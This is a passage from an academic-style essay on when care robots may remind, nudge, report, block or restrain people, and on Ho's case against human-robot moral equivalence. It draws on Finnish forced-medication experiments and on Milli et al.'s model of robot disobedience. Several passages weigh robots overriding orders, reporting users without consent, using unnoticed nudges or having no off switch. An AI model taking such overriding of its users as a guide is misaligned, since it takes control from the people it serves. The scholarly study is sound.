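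Hooker and Kim doubt that professional intuitions are better than anyone else's. Even if they are, knowing what is best for a competent adult does not give an expert authority over her, just as a dietician has no authority over what a stranger eats. The best reply is that the experts' judgments determine what the robot should do, not what the patient should do. Nurses follow professional codes that their patients did not write, and a code can require a nurse to ring the doctor without requiring the patient to do anything. This is a good defence of reminding and warning. It is a weaker defence of reporting, because the patient loses control over who knows about her decision, and it does not justify force.

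The Andersons would also keep machines from making decisions on which ethicists disagree. They expect it to be easier to agree on how machines should treat people than on how people should treat one another. Hooker and Kim object that a robot may not be able to avoid the decision, since doing nothing is also a choice. The robot could at least choose the action that leaves most of the decision with the patient.

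### Nudging people to be fairer

A robot can also steer its user for somebody else's sake. In *Robotic Nudges*, Borenstein and Arkin imagine a robot that taps a parent whose child has been watching television alone for a long time while the parent works. The tap is meant to benefit the child, so it is not paternalism, but the parent might take it as an accusation.

Borenstein and Arkin base their main example on the philosopher John Rawls's two principles of justice. The first gives each person the most extensive basic liberties that everyone else can have too. The second permits social and economic inequalities only if they benefit everyone, and in particular the least advantaged. If the world would be better with more people promoting justice in this sense, and robots can encourage people to promote it, there is a case for building such robots.

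Borenstein and Arkin cite research suggesting that children develop a dislike of inequality between the ages of three and eight, but tend to favour their own group. A robot could smile when a child shares a toy, look disappointed when she refuses, and encourage her to play with children she does not know. It could also look through an adult's calendar and suggest volunteering for a literacy campaign in a free hour. Borenstein and Arkin offer these ideas for discussion and say that another ethical theory could replace Rawls's.

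The argument is weakest where it applies Rawls's principles to the toy box. Rawls meant them mainly for a society's basic institutions, such as its constitution and economy, and did not expect people to apply them to everyday choices such as how to spend a free evening. He also gave liberty priority over his second principle, so a robot that manipulated people into generosity would fit his theory badly.

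Users may also be unaware that a robot is nudging them. Arkin and others have been exploring whether subtle cues influence people more than lectures do. If so, the most effective nudge may be one that the user does not notice, such as a tilt of the head, and so cannot object to. The opt-in design, one of three that Formosa borrowed from Borenstein and Arkin, largely solves this problem, because a user can agree to a kind of nudge without knowing about each one beforehand, as a smoker might ask a friend to distract him whenever he reaches for a cigarette. An opt-out design gives much weaker evidence of consent, because people tend to leave settings alone.

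### Robots as moral guardians

The "no way out" design comes close to making the robot a moral guardian. Borenstein and Arkin reason that if protecting society matters more than the user's autonomy, perhaps nobody should be able to switch off the robot's nudges. They write that one could even argue a companion robot has a duty to warn the authorities when it can reliably anticipate certain antisocial behaviour. They acknowledge that critics would object to protect liberty and privacy.

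A full guardian would also stop people from harming themselves or others. It might take the tablets from a woman about to swallow a fatal dose, or stand between a man and the neighbour he is about to hit. Hooker and Kim's theory offers some support for stopping wrongdoing. They hold that preventing someone from stealing a bicycle does not violate the thief's autonomy, because his reasons are incoherent. If everyone who could get away with theft stole, owners would take precautions and he could no longer get away with it. They add that stopping him might still be wrong for other reasons.

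The case for intervening depends heavily on those other reasons. Lying to get out of a dinner fails the same test, so a robot that cut off the phone call would not violate the liar's autonomy either. A better reason to stop the man from hitting his neighbour is that the neighbour has a claim not to be hit. This reason would limit the guardian to preventing serious wrongs against other people, so it would not interfere with white lies. The Andersons' car takes control on similar grounds when a driver is about to hit a pedestrian and has not begun to brake.

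If a person would harm only herself, a guardian cannot justify stopping her as protecting someone else. It has to rely on the usual grounds for paternalism.

### Which grounds justify which interference

A robot needs little justification for reminding a person of something or arguing with them, if it is honest and stops when they have had enough. Harsher interventions need one of four grounds, some of which justify more than others.

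| Ground | What it can justify | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Consent in advance | Persuading, refusing, reporting or blocking, as agreed | The person had a real alternative and can withdraw |
| Emergency | Refusing, reporting or blocking, and compelling for a moment | It ends when the danger passes or the person understands it |
| Reversibility | Nothing by itself, but it favours a short block over a lasting one | Some effects of a brief interference may last |
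| Incapacity | Persuading, refusing, reporting, and blocking until a responsible person takes over | The decision does not pass to the robot |

**Consent in advance.** Hooker and Kim consider a home where a robot reports missed medicine and residents then lose certain privileges, possibly including outings. The report doesn't interfere with the plans of a resident who has accepted this policy, because she plans to go on an outing only if she has taken her medicine. A resident who never agreed may plan to go anyway, and the policy interferes with that plan. Hooker and Kim want staff to discuss the policy with residents instead of handing them papers to sign, and they say residents must have realistic alternatives. But plans change, and if a woman who once agreed to be held back is now struggling to get free, her earlier agreement is a poor justification for holding her, except perhaps during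 a short delay she chose herself.

In another of Hooker and Kim's examples, a pedestrian intends to cross the road when no cars are coming, but a car is coming and she cannot hear the warning. Pulling her out of its path does not violate her autonomy, because she never planned to cross in front of a car. If the road were empty, the same pull would clearly violate it. Pulling someone is a form of compelling, the harshest degree of intervention, so even that can be justified for a second or two in an emergency.

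**Reversibility.** Borenstein and Arkin point out that people can shut a robot off, which may make its influence easier to reverse than a biomedical attempt to improve someone's character. That advantage disappears if the design has no off switch, and a habit learned in childhood may outlast the robot. Reporting can also be harder to reverse than a brief block, since a robot can unlock a cabinet after ten minutes but cannot make a daughter forget a message. The block may therefore be easier to justify, even though a report leaves the person freer to act.

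**Incapacity.** Borenstein and Arkin find widespread agreement that nudging is generally permissible with children and people whose capacity is diminished. If a man with dementia tries to go out in the snow in his pyjamas, a robot could keep the door shut while it rings his son. The son or a nurse should then decide what to do, since the man's inability to make the decision doesn't show that the robot can make it. Less urgent interventions, such as making him take a bath, can wait until one of them arrives.

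### Robots that alert carers

Companion robots already in homes rely mostly on consent given in advance. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026), two of whose authors work for Intuition Robotics, analyses the ethical code that the company wrote for its products. The company's robot, ElliQ, can notify a caregiver if its user is not feeling well, but under the code it may share data only with her explicit and specific permission. If a caregiver suggests a goal for her, ElliQ must get her agreement before promoting it. Healthcare professionals can set some goals, such as medication instructions, once she has connected them to the robot.

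These rules give the user more control than the Andersons' robot does, since that robot may email a competent patient's doctor without the patient's consent. While developing ElliQ, the company's team considered whether a caregiver who had paid for the robot should have a claim on the data, and decided that control belonged to the user. The code is less firm about persuasion. It describes the power to "drive human behavior change" and says that the user's wishes should govern unprompted recommendations "when possible". The code is also better evidence of what the company intends than of what happens in people's homes.

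Another company, AIBUILD, has announced mobile robots that would report much subtler signs. According to techAU's *AIBUILD’s emotion-aware companion robots, the missing piece in proactive Australian aged care*, the robots would learn a person's normal posture, routine and speech, send updates to family through an app, and give care providers a separate analysis of trends. AIBUILD promises warnings days or even weeks before a crisis, but its announcement is not evidence that the robots can provide them.

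It is harder to consent to such reports than to a fall alert. A woman may be glad for her son to know that she has fallen, but not that she has sounded low for several days, which she may not have noticed herself. Both companies describe alerts to relatives or care workers, not automatic calls to an ambulance.

### Applying the view to the three cases

When the competent patient refuses her pill, the robot may remind her again and warn her about the consequences. If the pill would only make her a little more comfortable, the robot should then accept her decision. If skipping it could harm her, the Andersons would have the robot notify her doctor even without her agreement. Hooker and Kim quote a version of the Andersons' principle that allows a healthcare worker to challenge only decisions that are not fully autonomous. Under that version, the robot would leave her alone, because she understands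 the risks and has thought them over. The ban on forced treatment should also rule out slipping the drug into her food, since she would be swallowing a medicine she had refused.

One drink probably does the man with alcoholism little further harm, so the Andersons' method might support warning him tonight, and messaging his doctor only if he were drinking dangerous amounts. A guardian robot would lock the cabinet, which is hard to justify on an ordinary evening unless he asked for it when he was sober, because he is not in immediate danger and may well have the capacity to decide for himself. If he collapses and does not answer the robot, it should call for help at once.

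On this view too, the robot may block the blind pedestrian at the kerb until he knows about the car. This view would also let it pull him out of the car's path. If he then says he wants to walk in front of the car, the robot should keep blocking him for the driver's sake and call someone, since he may be in a crisis that has nothing to do with crossing the road.

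## Whether it matters that the one who interferes is a robot

A nurse or a care robot might stop a confused man from going out into the snow, with the same skill and for the same length of time. If the nurse acts rightly, it is natural to assume that the robot does too, because the usual grounds for interfering, such as an emergency or the man's earlier consent, concern him and his situation, not who interferes.

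### The equivalence thesis

The equivalence thesis is the claim that if an act is permissible for a human, it is permissible for a robot in the same position. Ho, who rejects the thesis, states it as the claim that humans and robots in the same circumstances have the same moral reasons for and against an act. He thinks it is especially tempting to people who hold the behaviourist conception of moral agency, because they see no essential difference between a human moral agent and a robot that behaves equally well.

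Ho uses "reasons" to mean normative reasons, which are facts that count for or against an act, whether or not anyone thinks about them. When a father jumps in to save his drowning daughter without a moment's thought, the fact that he can swim well enough to save her still helps to justify his act. In this sense there can be a reason for a robot to save her, even if the robot understands nothing about reasons.

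Some reasons depend on who is acting. Ho describes James, an obese seven-year-old. His health gives anyone a reason to make him lose weight, and his wishes give anyone a reason to leave him alone. But Mary has an extra reason to step in because she is his mother, so she might be right to put him on a diet against his will when his doctor would not be. Philosophers call such a reason agent-relative. Agent-relative reasons that come from a particular relationship are compatible with the equivalence thesis, because a human outside the relationship would lack them just as a robot would. Ho's argument requires an agent-relative reason that all humans have and robots do not.

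### Ho's argument

Ho finds such a reason in the work of the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who wrote about reactive attitudes such as gratitude and resentment. The argument runs as follows:

1. Humans are by default participants in interpersonal relationships, even with strangers, and expect goodwill and respect from one another.
2. When someone meets or disappoints this expectation, it is appropriate to respond with reactive attitudes.
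3. These attitudes belong to a framework that gives the participants reasons to feel and act in certain ways. One of them is a reason to show goodwill to a person in trouble, sometimes even after the person has declined help.
4. Every human capable of moral agency therefore has some reason to act paternalistically just by being a human among humans. Ho calls it "human-relative reason". Other reasons can outweigh it.
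5. Robots without emotions or a will of their own are not participants by default, so they lack this reason.
6. Other things being equal, a human therefore has a stronger case for interfering than a robot has, and in some situations a human may interfere when a robot may not.

The argument depends mostly on the third step, and Ho's own example supports only a mild version of it. Jane falls on some stairs and cannot get up at once. Charlie, a stranger, comes over to help, but she waves him away and says she can manage. Ho thinks Charlie may still express concern and ask again, although it would be less appropriate for him to pull her to her feet. The example shows that goodwill can justify a second offer, but not that it strengthens the case for using force, which is where people most want to know whether a robot is different.

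### Tom, Rachel and the robots

Ho's main case involves force. Tom is seriously ill and in great pain, and after thinking it through he has decided to end his life. In one version he lives in a society where robots are everywhere, and they stop him. In the other, a passer-by called Rachel tries to talk him out of it, fails, and then stops him. Ho supposes that Rachel and the robots are both justified, but he finds it less awful for Tom when Rachel stops him.

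He gives two reasons. The first is that Rachel acts because she cares about Tom, whereas a robot cares about nothing. The second is that Tom can be angry with Rachel for disregarding his decision, she can tell him she meant no disrespect, and he may eventually forgive her. Being angry with a robot is pointless because it had no ill will towards him, so he is left with his frustration.

Ho finds the same frustration in the film *I, Robot*. A robot rescues a detective from drowning, although he keeps telling it to save a girl instead. It calculates that he has a 45 per cent chance of survival and she has 11 per cent. He distrusts robots from then on. A human rescuer might have made the same choice, but the detective could have blamed that person for not listening.

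Ho's two versions of Tom's case differ in more than who stops him. Rachel only happens to be passing, and tomorrow Tom may be alone. The robots are everywhere and stronger than he is, so he can never act on his decision. A fairer comparison would be between the robots and human guards on every corner, or between Rachel and a single robot. The guards seem about as oppressive as the robots, even if every guard is kind. The robots in the story are therefore awful partly because Tom cannot get away from them.

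The point about resentment also supports human interference less than Ho suggests. If Tom has good grounds to resent Rachel, it is because she may have treated him with disrespect, which a robot cannot do. Humans can show contempt as well as goodwill, and a nurse who sneers at a patient while holding him down does something worse than a machine that applies the same pressure. Any advantage humans have here therefore depends on how the particular human behaves.

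The argument would be better if it were about how Tom and whoever stops him can respond to each other. Rachel can listen to him, change her mind, and still answer for what she did years later. A robot that runs on a language model can also listen, change what it does and explain its actions, so this difference is smaller than it was when Ho wrote. But the robot still has nothing at stake in whether Tom forgives it, and its apology would express regret only if it had any.

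### How much difference the reason could make

Suppose that human-relative reason exists. Let *W* be the strength of the reasons of welfare for interfering, *A* the strength of the reasons of autonomy against it, and *H* the strength of the human-relative reason. Reasons do not really come with numbers attached, but the letters help to show when *H* would change the answer. A human may interfere if *W* + *H* is greater than *A*, while a robot may interfere only if *W* is greater than *A*. The two answers differ only when

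*W* ≤ *A* < *W* + *H*

If a blind pedestrian at the kerb does not know that a car is coming, *W* is far greater than *A*, so a human guide or a robot guide may hold him back. If a competent patient refuses a pill that would make her slightly more comfortable, *A* is far greater than *W*, and neither a nurse nor a robot may force it on her. Ho's reason could change the answer only when *W* and *A* are close.

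In those cases, the benefit to the patient is not enough to justify overruling her, but a nurse may do so anyway because the nurse is a fellow human who wishes her well. That reason is hardest to accept here. The patient could fairly reply that the nurse's kind feelings do not reduce her right to refuse, since otherwise warm-hearted people would have more authority over her body than cold ones.

The reason is more convincing as a basis for choosing between helpers than for giving humans and robots different permissions. If someone has to restrain a delirious man, and a nurse and a robot are both available, it seems better for the nurse to do it. Ho also concludes that, other things being equal, a human is preferable when we can choose.

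Ho accepts that other things are often unequal. A robot may be able to lift a man without hurting him when a tired nurse would drop him, or it may be the only helper within reach. Ho answers that only certain robots have such advantages, and only in certain situations, whereas human-relative reason is generally available to humans and never by default to robots. That general difference is enough to refute the claim that humans and robots always have the same reasons. It does not help anyone decide whether to let a robot restrain people, because a strong particular reason can outweigh a slight general one every time, and Ho does not estimate how strong his reason is.

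### Robots that act for people who care

People built the robot that stops Tom and put it there. If they were worried about him and others like him, the robot may be only their instrument, and then the goodwill behind the interference is human. Ho accepts that people's goodwill can reach someone through a robot, and he thinks resentment should go to whoever deployed the machine. But he denies that this makes the robot's act equivalent to a human's.

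He imagines a father who buys the best available care robot to look after his daughter and spends little time with her himself. The robot behaves like a loving parent, and the father may sincerely believe it does the job better than he could. The daughter may still reasonably feel he does not love her enough, because a loving father would learn to look after her.

The example is persuasive about fatherhood, where spending time together is a large part of what a child wants, but interference doesn't depend on presence in the same way. A mother who fits a gate at the top of the stairs protects her toddler as lovingly as if she stood guard there all day, and the child has no reason to complain that the gate lacks feeling. Likewise, an adult who has agreed to let her son decide when her front door should stay locked may see the lock as an expression of his concern.

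Whether the surrogate objection succeeds against Ho depends largely on whether the people behind the robot have the particular person in mind. If a nurse who knows the man in the snow looks through the robot's camera and tells it to keep the door shut for five minutes, the decision is hers, and she can explain it to him that evening. If the door stays shut because of a setting that a company chose for 10,000 customers, the company may have meant well, but nobody made a decision about him. The objection therefore succeeds in the nurse's case and largely fails in the company's. It also weakens Ho's claim that resentment at robots is empty, since by Ho's own account the man has someone to resent in both cases.

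### Robots as companions or as persons

People become attached to their robots, and some would rather take orders from a familiar machine than from a stranger. Critics might compare such a robot to a pet and say that it participates in a relationship, so it has human-relative reason after all. Ho replies that a dog has feelings and can be loyal, while the robots he has in mind have no feelings. He also repeats that a relationship with a robot exists only if its owner chooses to have one. He argues that an owner who has made this choice is willing to let the robot interfere, so the interference is not paternalism.

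Ho is right that the attachment depends on the owner's choice, but that choice does not amount to consent to each later act. A husband who hides his wife's car keys for her own good is acting paternalistically, and she can object even though she chose to marry him. Similarly, a man who welcomed a robot into his home and talks to it every evening has not agreed to whatever it may do to protect him.

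Ho's argument also assumes that the robots have no inner life and so are not persons. If a robot were a person, it could have human-relative reason, and he thinks it would also deserve human rights, so he considers it unwise to build one. Some of his critics would say that a robot that behaves exactly as if it had goodwill does have goodwill. Ho finds this theory of mind controversial. He also points out that anyone who accepts it should count the robot as a person, and his argument is not meant to apply to robots that are persons.

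This reply keeps the argument consistent but makes it conditional on the robot having no inner life. It shows at most that such a robot lacks one reason that humans have. Anyone unsure whether a future robot feels anything will be equally unsure whether the argument applies to it. Few people will have that doubt about a robot like ElliQ, which repeatedly reminds its user to drink water.

### A nurse ordered to force a drug on a patient

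Ho reports his own intuition about Tom's case. Psychologists have since asked several thousand people about similar cases. The fullest study of cases involving medication is *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, 2023).

They first interviewed 30 people aged 69 to 97 in nine care homes in southern Finland. Each resident heard a story in which a robot nurse forcibly medicates a patient. Most reacted with aversion or fear, mainly because the patient had lost control over what happened to them. Many talked about this loss of control so intently that they forgot the nurse was a robot.

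When the interviewer asked how they would feel about a human nurse, the residents disagreed. Some thought a human would be more unnerving, because a human would know what they were doing and would violate the patient's autonomy on purpose. Many others said that they could at least ask a human for reasons, or that a human could show some empathy. One 73-year-old woman pointed out that a human nurse could go back to the doctor and ask what the order meant. Two thirds of the residents held the doctor or the programmer responsible for what the robot did, and many were adamant that the robot was not.

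In the four experiments, people read a story set in 2035 about a patient in compulsory treatment who refuses a medicine. The nurse is either a woman called Lena or a robot with a similar name. The chief physician has told the nurse that the patient must take the medicine, but the nurse has reason to believe it is not absolutely necessary. Depending on the version, the nurse either forces the patient to take it or defies the physician and respects the refusal. Each reader saw one version and rated the nurse's conduct on ten items, such as whether it was morally right, necessary or inhumane. The researchers combined these ratings into a score from 1 to 7.

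| Where | People after exclusions | What else varied | How much lower the robot scored than the human for forcing the drug | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library in Espoo | 135 | Nothing | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Online | 981 | Whether the nurse was good at the job | 0.58 if competent, 0.68 if not | 0.02 |
| Library in Helsinki | 267 | Whether the patient was alive the next day | 0.56 if alive, 0.70 if dead | 0.03 |
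| Online | 500 | Whether the doctor was a human or an AI | 1.44, apparently the sum of the gaps for the two doctors | 0.06 |

The effect size is partial eta squared for the interaction between the nurse and the decision, which is roughly the share of otherwise unexplained variation in scores that comes from people judging the robot's use of force differently from the human's. The shares are small, but the pattern appeared in all four experiments. Robots scored worse than humans only when they forced the drug. When the nurse respected the refusal, robots generally scored about the same as humans, and in the last experiment people rated disobedience highest when a robot defied an AI doctor.

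The researchers varied the other details to rule out simpler explanations. The gap did not close when the story praised the robot's precision, as it should have if people disliked the robot's use of force only because they expected robots to be clumsy. It also remained when an AI had given the order, so people were not just objecting to a machine that obeyed a human too readily.

The stories raise other doubts. Lena "decides" to follow the order, while the robot "calculates" that this is better, and the colder verb may have made the robot's use of force seem more callous. The verb cannot be the whole explanation, because the robot also "calculates" when it respects the refusal, and it was not judged more harshly there. The drug was also not strictly necessary, so the nurse had a weak case for using force. People might care less whether a human or a robot gives the injection if the patient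 would otherwise die by morning. And a patient in compulsory treatment may not be competent, so the story is a poor guide to the case of the competent woman who refuses her daily pill.

### Insisting without force

Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics 4.0*, adapted the story to a patient, Mrs M., who has a physical illness but no cognitive problems and refuses her medicine because it is unpleasant. Lena, again a nurse or a robot, explains either the benefits of taking it or the harm of not taking it. Lena then either respects the refusal or says that she does not accept it and that Mrs M. will have to take the medicine. Nobody uses force. The final sample was 524 people, mostly from Brazil and Portugal.

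| Rating from 1 to 7 | Lena respects the refusal | Lena does not accept it | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral acceptance | 5.16 | 4.54 | 0.082 |
| Warmth | 4.88 | 3.39 | 0.246 |
| Competence | 4.83 | 5.14 | 0.016 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.11 | 5.37 | 0.013 |

Respecting the refusal made Lena seem much warmer, but slightly less competent and trustworthy. Trust differed only when Lena had stressed the benefits of the medicine. Perhaps people thought that a carer who gives in does not believe her own advice, or that one who stands firm knows more.

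Contrary to what Soares and colleagues expected, people accepted the robot's conduct about as much as the human's, whether or not Lena accepted the refusal. This is the important result for the equivalence thesis. People did see the human as somewhat warmer (4.28 against 3.98) and considerably more responsible for the decision (4.44 against 3.30). The obvious explanation for the difference from the Finnish experiments is that Lena insists only in words, so readers did not picture a machine overpowering a patient. Another possible explanation is that the human nurse in the story also follows instructions from an AI system, which could have made her seem more like the robot.

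Other research has also found a small overall difference between robots and humans. In *Humans and robots are nearly ethically equivalent*, Jorgenson, Willems and colleagues (2024) report two online experiments, partly repeating earlier work, on whether people hold robots to the same ethical standards as humans. They concluded that people nearly do. This finding is about the public's views, so Ho could still be right about the reasons.

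### Which actions people would allow

Vanderelst and Willems wanted to know whether people could agree on rules for a care robot. Designers might build in any rules people agreed on, but without agreement, each user might have to adjust the robot. In the survey, 223 Americans read about Annie, who will develop one of eight medical conditions if she does not take her medicine, and chose which of twelve actions her robot could take.

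They agreed that the robot may repeat its request and that it must never physically restrain her, however serious the condition. For the three most severe conditions, they also thought it acceptable to inform her doctor or someone she trusts. They considered it wrong for the robot to do nothing if she was going to have an episode of acute schizophrenia. They agreed much less about telling other people when the condition was mild. Because the survey covered only a robot, it cannot show whether people would let a nurse restrain Annie. But its results fit the impression from the experiments that people object most to physical force by a robot and less to words.

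### Who owns the robot

Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports a poll by the Open Roboethics initiative on a case similar to that of the man with alcoholism who orders a drink from his robot. In the poll's scenario, Emma is 68 and cannot fetch things for herself, and her doctor has advised her to stop drinking. Robohub's *Should ownership influence the decision-making of a care robot?* (2015) explains that the initiative had become interested in ownership because a care robot might belong to the patient, a hospital or a worried relative.

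In a poll with 325 responses, more than three quarters of respondents said the robot should bring Emma the drink at least some of the time if she owned the robot, but fewer than half said so if someone else owned it. Answers shifted similarly for Jack, a severely obese man recovering from a stroke who wants junk food. Almost half of those who thought the robot should always obey an owner switched to "never" when the robot belonged to somebody else.

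Poll respondents split evenly when asked directly whether ownership should affect the robot's decision. One commenter suggested that the robot refuse once or twice, in a caring tone, and then obey.

Ownership is a weak basis for deciding whether Emma gets her whisky. Who pays for a robot matters for deciding who may sell it or lend it out, but a hospital that lends a patient a wheelchair does not gain a say in whether she uses it to go to the pub. Respondents may have been thinking about whom the robot works for. People expect a butler to pour the drink and a nurse employed by a hospital to hesitate, and both are human. If respondents had this in mind, they were applying a familiar distinction between human roles to robots. The poll cannot settle the matter because it did not ask about a human carer, and its respondents were self-selected.

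### Decisions at the end of life

The largest set of experiments concerns doctors. *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 5,837 people in total. In the basic story, Andy has been in a coma for five years after a traffic accident and will probably never wake. A human or robot doctor either turns off his life support or keeps it on. Readers again rated the decision from 1 to 7.

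| Decision and patient | People in the experiment | How much lower the robot doctor scored |
|---|---|---|
| Turning off life support, patient in a coma (English speakers) | 628 | 0.76 |
| Turning off life support, patient in a coma (Czech speakers) | 301 | 0.52 |
| Keeping life support on, patient in a coma | The same two groups | No significant difference |
| Withdrawing a respirator from a conscious patient who asks to die | 830, across four kinds of treatment | 0.29, not significant |
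| Turning off life support, both doctors highly competent | 1,089, across all conditions | 0.15, not significant |
| Keeping life support on, both doctors highly competent | The same group | 0.47 |

The gap between humans and robots disappeared when the doctor kept Andy alive, and a third experiment with 1,154 people confirmed this. In that experiment and two smaller ones, one agent recommended turning off the life support and another made the decision. Approval was highest when both were human, lower when only one was, and lowest when both were machines.

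It is less clear whether the gap disappears when a conscious patient asks to die. The paper's abstract mentions two such conditions, a lethal injection and the removal of a respirator at the patient's request, but the detailed results support the claim only for the respirator. For the lethal injection, people still preferred the human doctor, and the robot's rating fell especially low. Even for the respirator, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap ran from −0.11 to 0.70, so the result is compatible with no gap and also with one as large as Andy's. The experiment therefore does not establish that people trust robots to withdraw treatment as long as the patient has asked.

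Competence made a difference here, unlike in the experiments on forced medication. When the story described both the human and the AI doctor as highly skilled, people approved equally of either one turning off life support, but they now preferred the human when the doctor kept it on. In a last experiment, with 1,097 people and only AI doctors, people approved slightly more when the AI could explain how it reached its decision. An AI that couldn't explain its decision would have needed to be about 12 percentage points more accurate to get the same approval.

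These results complicate the simplest reading of the nursing experiments, that people mind a robot only when it overrules someone. Forcing a drug on a patient overrules the patient's choice, but turning off Andy's life support does not, because he has not expressed any wish. Nor does giving a lethal drug to a patient who has begged for one. People may be reluctant to let a machine do anything grave and irreversible to a person's body, including overruling a refusal. But forced medication need not be irreversible, and this does not explain why a skilled robot lost approval for keeping Andy alive. Laakasuo and colleagues say that no existing theory predicts when the gap will appear, and they call their experiments exploratory because none of their predictions held consistently.

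Ho's theory does not predict the pattern either. It fits the finding that people are more tolerant of a human who forces a drug on a patient. It fits the case of Mrs M. less well, because it implies that her robot had a weaker case than her nurse for not accepting her refusal. It also does not explain why the gap over Andy's life support closes when the robot is good at its job, since a skilled robot is no more capable of goodwill than a clumsy one. Ho was writing about what reasons there are, not about what people would say, so these findings do not refute the theory.

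### What judgements about stories can show

Ho's argument relies partly on his sense that Tom's situation is more awful when robots stop him. Surveys can test how widely others share such reactions. Some respondents share his when a robot interferes by force, but few do when it interferes verbally. If nearly everyone had judged human and robot interference alike in every story, Ho would have had to explain why his reaction deserved more weight than theirs.

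People's reactions can also matter in themselves. If being held down by a robot frightens patients more than being held down by a person, it harms them more, and a home has to take that into account even if the fear rests on a misunderstanding of how the robot works. The interviews with 30 care home residents are more useful here than the experiments, although they involved far fewer people, because the residents could imagine being the patient. Most of the people in the experiments were judging what happened to somebody else.

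We cannot read what is right directly from the ratings. In the Helsinki experiment, people rated the same decision lower if the patient died of a sudden illness the next day, although the story never connected the death to the nurse. The nurse could not have foreseen the death, so it is hard to see how it could have made the decision worse. Readers also preferred that an incompetent human nurse follow the order to use force and that a competent one defy it. It may make sense to want an incompetent nurse to defer to the doctor, but the patient had refused the drug in both stories, and her claim to be left alone did not depend on the nurse's competence.

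The scores also reflect more than whether an action was permissible. Laakasuo and colleagues included "insensitive" among their items, and Soares and colleagues asked whether Lena was nice. A robot could lose points on such items while doing something permissible, just as a surgeon can be brusque and still be right to operate. A lower score also doesn't necessarily mean that respondents thought the action was wrong. Mrs M.'s carer averaged 4.54 for refusing to accept her decision, which is on the approving side of the scale. Anyone who believes that a competent adult may refuse her medicine should conclude that the respondents were too lenient, not that her right to refuse is weaker.

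Averages hide the disagreement that matters most to a particular patient. Some of the Finnish residents dreaded a robot because nobody could reason with it, while others thought a human who used force would be worse because the human would mean it. A larger sample would not show either group to be mistaken. A care home with both nurses and robots could ask each resident, while she is well, which she would prefer to restrain her if that ever became necessary.

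## Whether a robot can know better than the person it serves

Anyone who interferes with a person for their own good, whether a nurse or a robot, needs to be right about that person. A robot that disobeys an order in effect assumes that the person has made a mistake or missed something. Computer scientists have worked out when, in theory, acting on that assumption leads to a better result than obeying, and several groups have tested how well current robots judge the orders they receive.

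### Orders as evidence of what a person wants

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person supervising a robot. At each step she orders one of several actions, and the robot either obeys or does something else. Both aim to get her as much as possible of what she values. She knows what that is, but the robot has to infer it from her orders.

Her orders are imperfect evidence because she is "noisily rational". The better an action is for her, the likelier she is to order it, but she sometimes orders a worse one:

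P(she orders *a*) ∝ exp(*Q*(*a*) / *β*)

Here *Q*(*a*) is the value of the action to her, and *β* measures how erratic her orders are. She almost always orders the best action when *β* is close to zero, and orders nearly at random when it is very large.

Milli and colleagues define the robot's obedience as the probability that it does what she orders. Its "autonomy advantage" is the extra value she can expect if the robot acts on its own estimate instead of her order:

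Δ = E[value of the robot's action − value of the ordered action]

("Autonomy" here means the robot's freedom to depart from orders, not the person's self-government.) If the robot's model of her is correct, four results follow:

- A robot that always obeys has an advantage of exactly zero, so a robot can improve on her orders only by sometimes disobeying.
- A robot that makes the best use of her past orders never does worse, on average, than an obedient one. It always obeys only if she never makes mistakes.
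- As the robot learns, it ends up following only those orders that are best for her.
- The more erratic she is, the more the robot can eventually gain for her. But it learns more slowly, because erratic orders reveal less about what she wants.

The robot's model of her may well be wrong. It consists of a list of features of possible actions, with a weight for how much she cares about each. In simulations, a robot with irrelevant features on its list obeyed more than it should have, but eventually reached the greatest possible advantage. A robot whose list left something out obeyed too little, and could leave her worse off than a robot that always obeyed. If the list leaves out pain, for example, an order that makes sense only because of pain looks like a mistake. If no set of weights would make the ordered action the best choice, the robot will not follow the order even the first time she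 gives it.

As a safeguard, Milli and colleagues suggest that a robot obey all orders for an initial period, ten orders in their simulation, and check how many of them it would have followed if each had been its only information. A robot of the right type with a complete list would have followed nearly all of them. If this robot would have followed fewer, its list is probably incomplete, and it should keep obeying. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

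### An illustration with a walking frame and a wheelchair

The numbers in this example are invented. A man goes to lunch either with a walking frame or in a wheelchair, and his robot brings whichever he orders. One is better for him by his own standards, and he orders that one 80 per cent of the time. The robot starts by assigning each a 50 per cent chance of being the better one. He orders the frame four times and then the wheelchair once.

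An order for the frame is four times as likely if the frame is better (0.8 against 0.2), so each one multiplies the odds that the frame is better by 4. After four such orders the odds are 256 to 1. The order for the wheelchair divides them by 4, leaving 64 to 1. The robot concludes that the order for the wheelchair was a mistake and brings the frame. If nothing about him has changed, it will be right about 98 per cent of the time.

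Now suppose he twisted his ankle during the night, before the fifth order, and the robot does not know. He gave the first four orders before the injury, so only the fifth is evidence about today, and on its own it favours the wheelchair by 4 to 1. The robot does the same calculation as before and brings the walking frame, although he cannot walk. A longer record of orders for the frame would only make it more confident. The check during the first ten orders might not help either, because the robot could have passed it months before he hurt himself.

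If he insists, and the robot treats each repetition as one more order of the same kind, he has to repeat himself three times to bring the odds back to even and a fourth time to get the wheelchair. It would be better if the robot allowed for changes it cannot see. If it estimates more than about a 20 per cent chance that the wheelchair has become the better choice since yesterday, his first order for it should be enough, because it is then more likely that something has changed than that he has misspoken. The robot could also ask him why he wants the wheelchair.

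A robot can also misjudge how rational he is. If it thinks he orders the better option only 60 per cent of the time, the odds after all five orders are 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, in favour of the frame. The robot is less confident, but it still brings the frame. More generally, Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that chooses whichever preferences make the person's orders most probable will act the same way whatever level of rationality it assumes.

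The robot's assumption about how often he is right matters if it also relies on other information. Suppose a physiotherapist's notes give it initial odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the wheelchair. If it correctly assumes that he is right 80 per cent of the time, his first four orders outweigh the notes and it brings the frame. If it assumes 60 per cent, it would still bring the wheelchair after he asked for the frame four times in a row. Designers who expect old people to be confused could easily build in an estimate that is too low.

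### Why an uncertain robot has reason to ask

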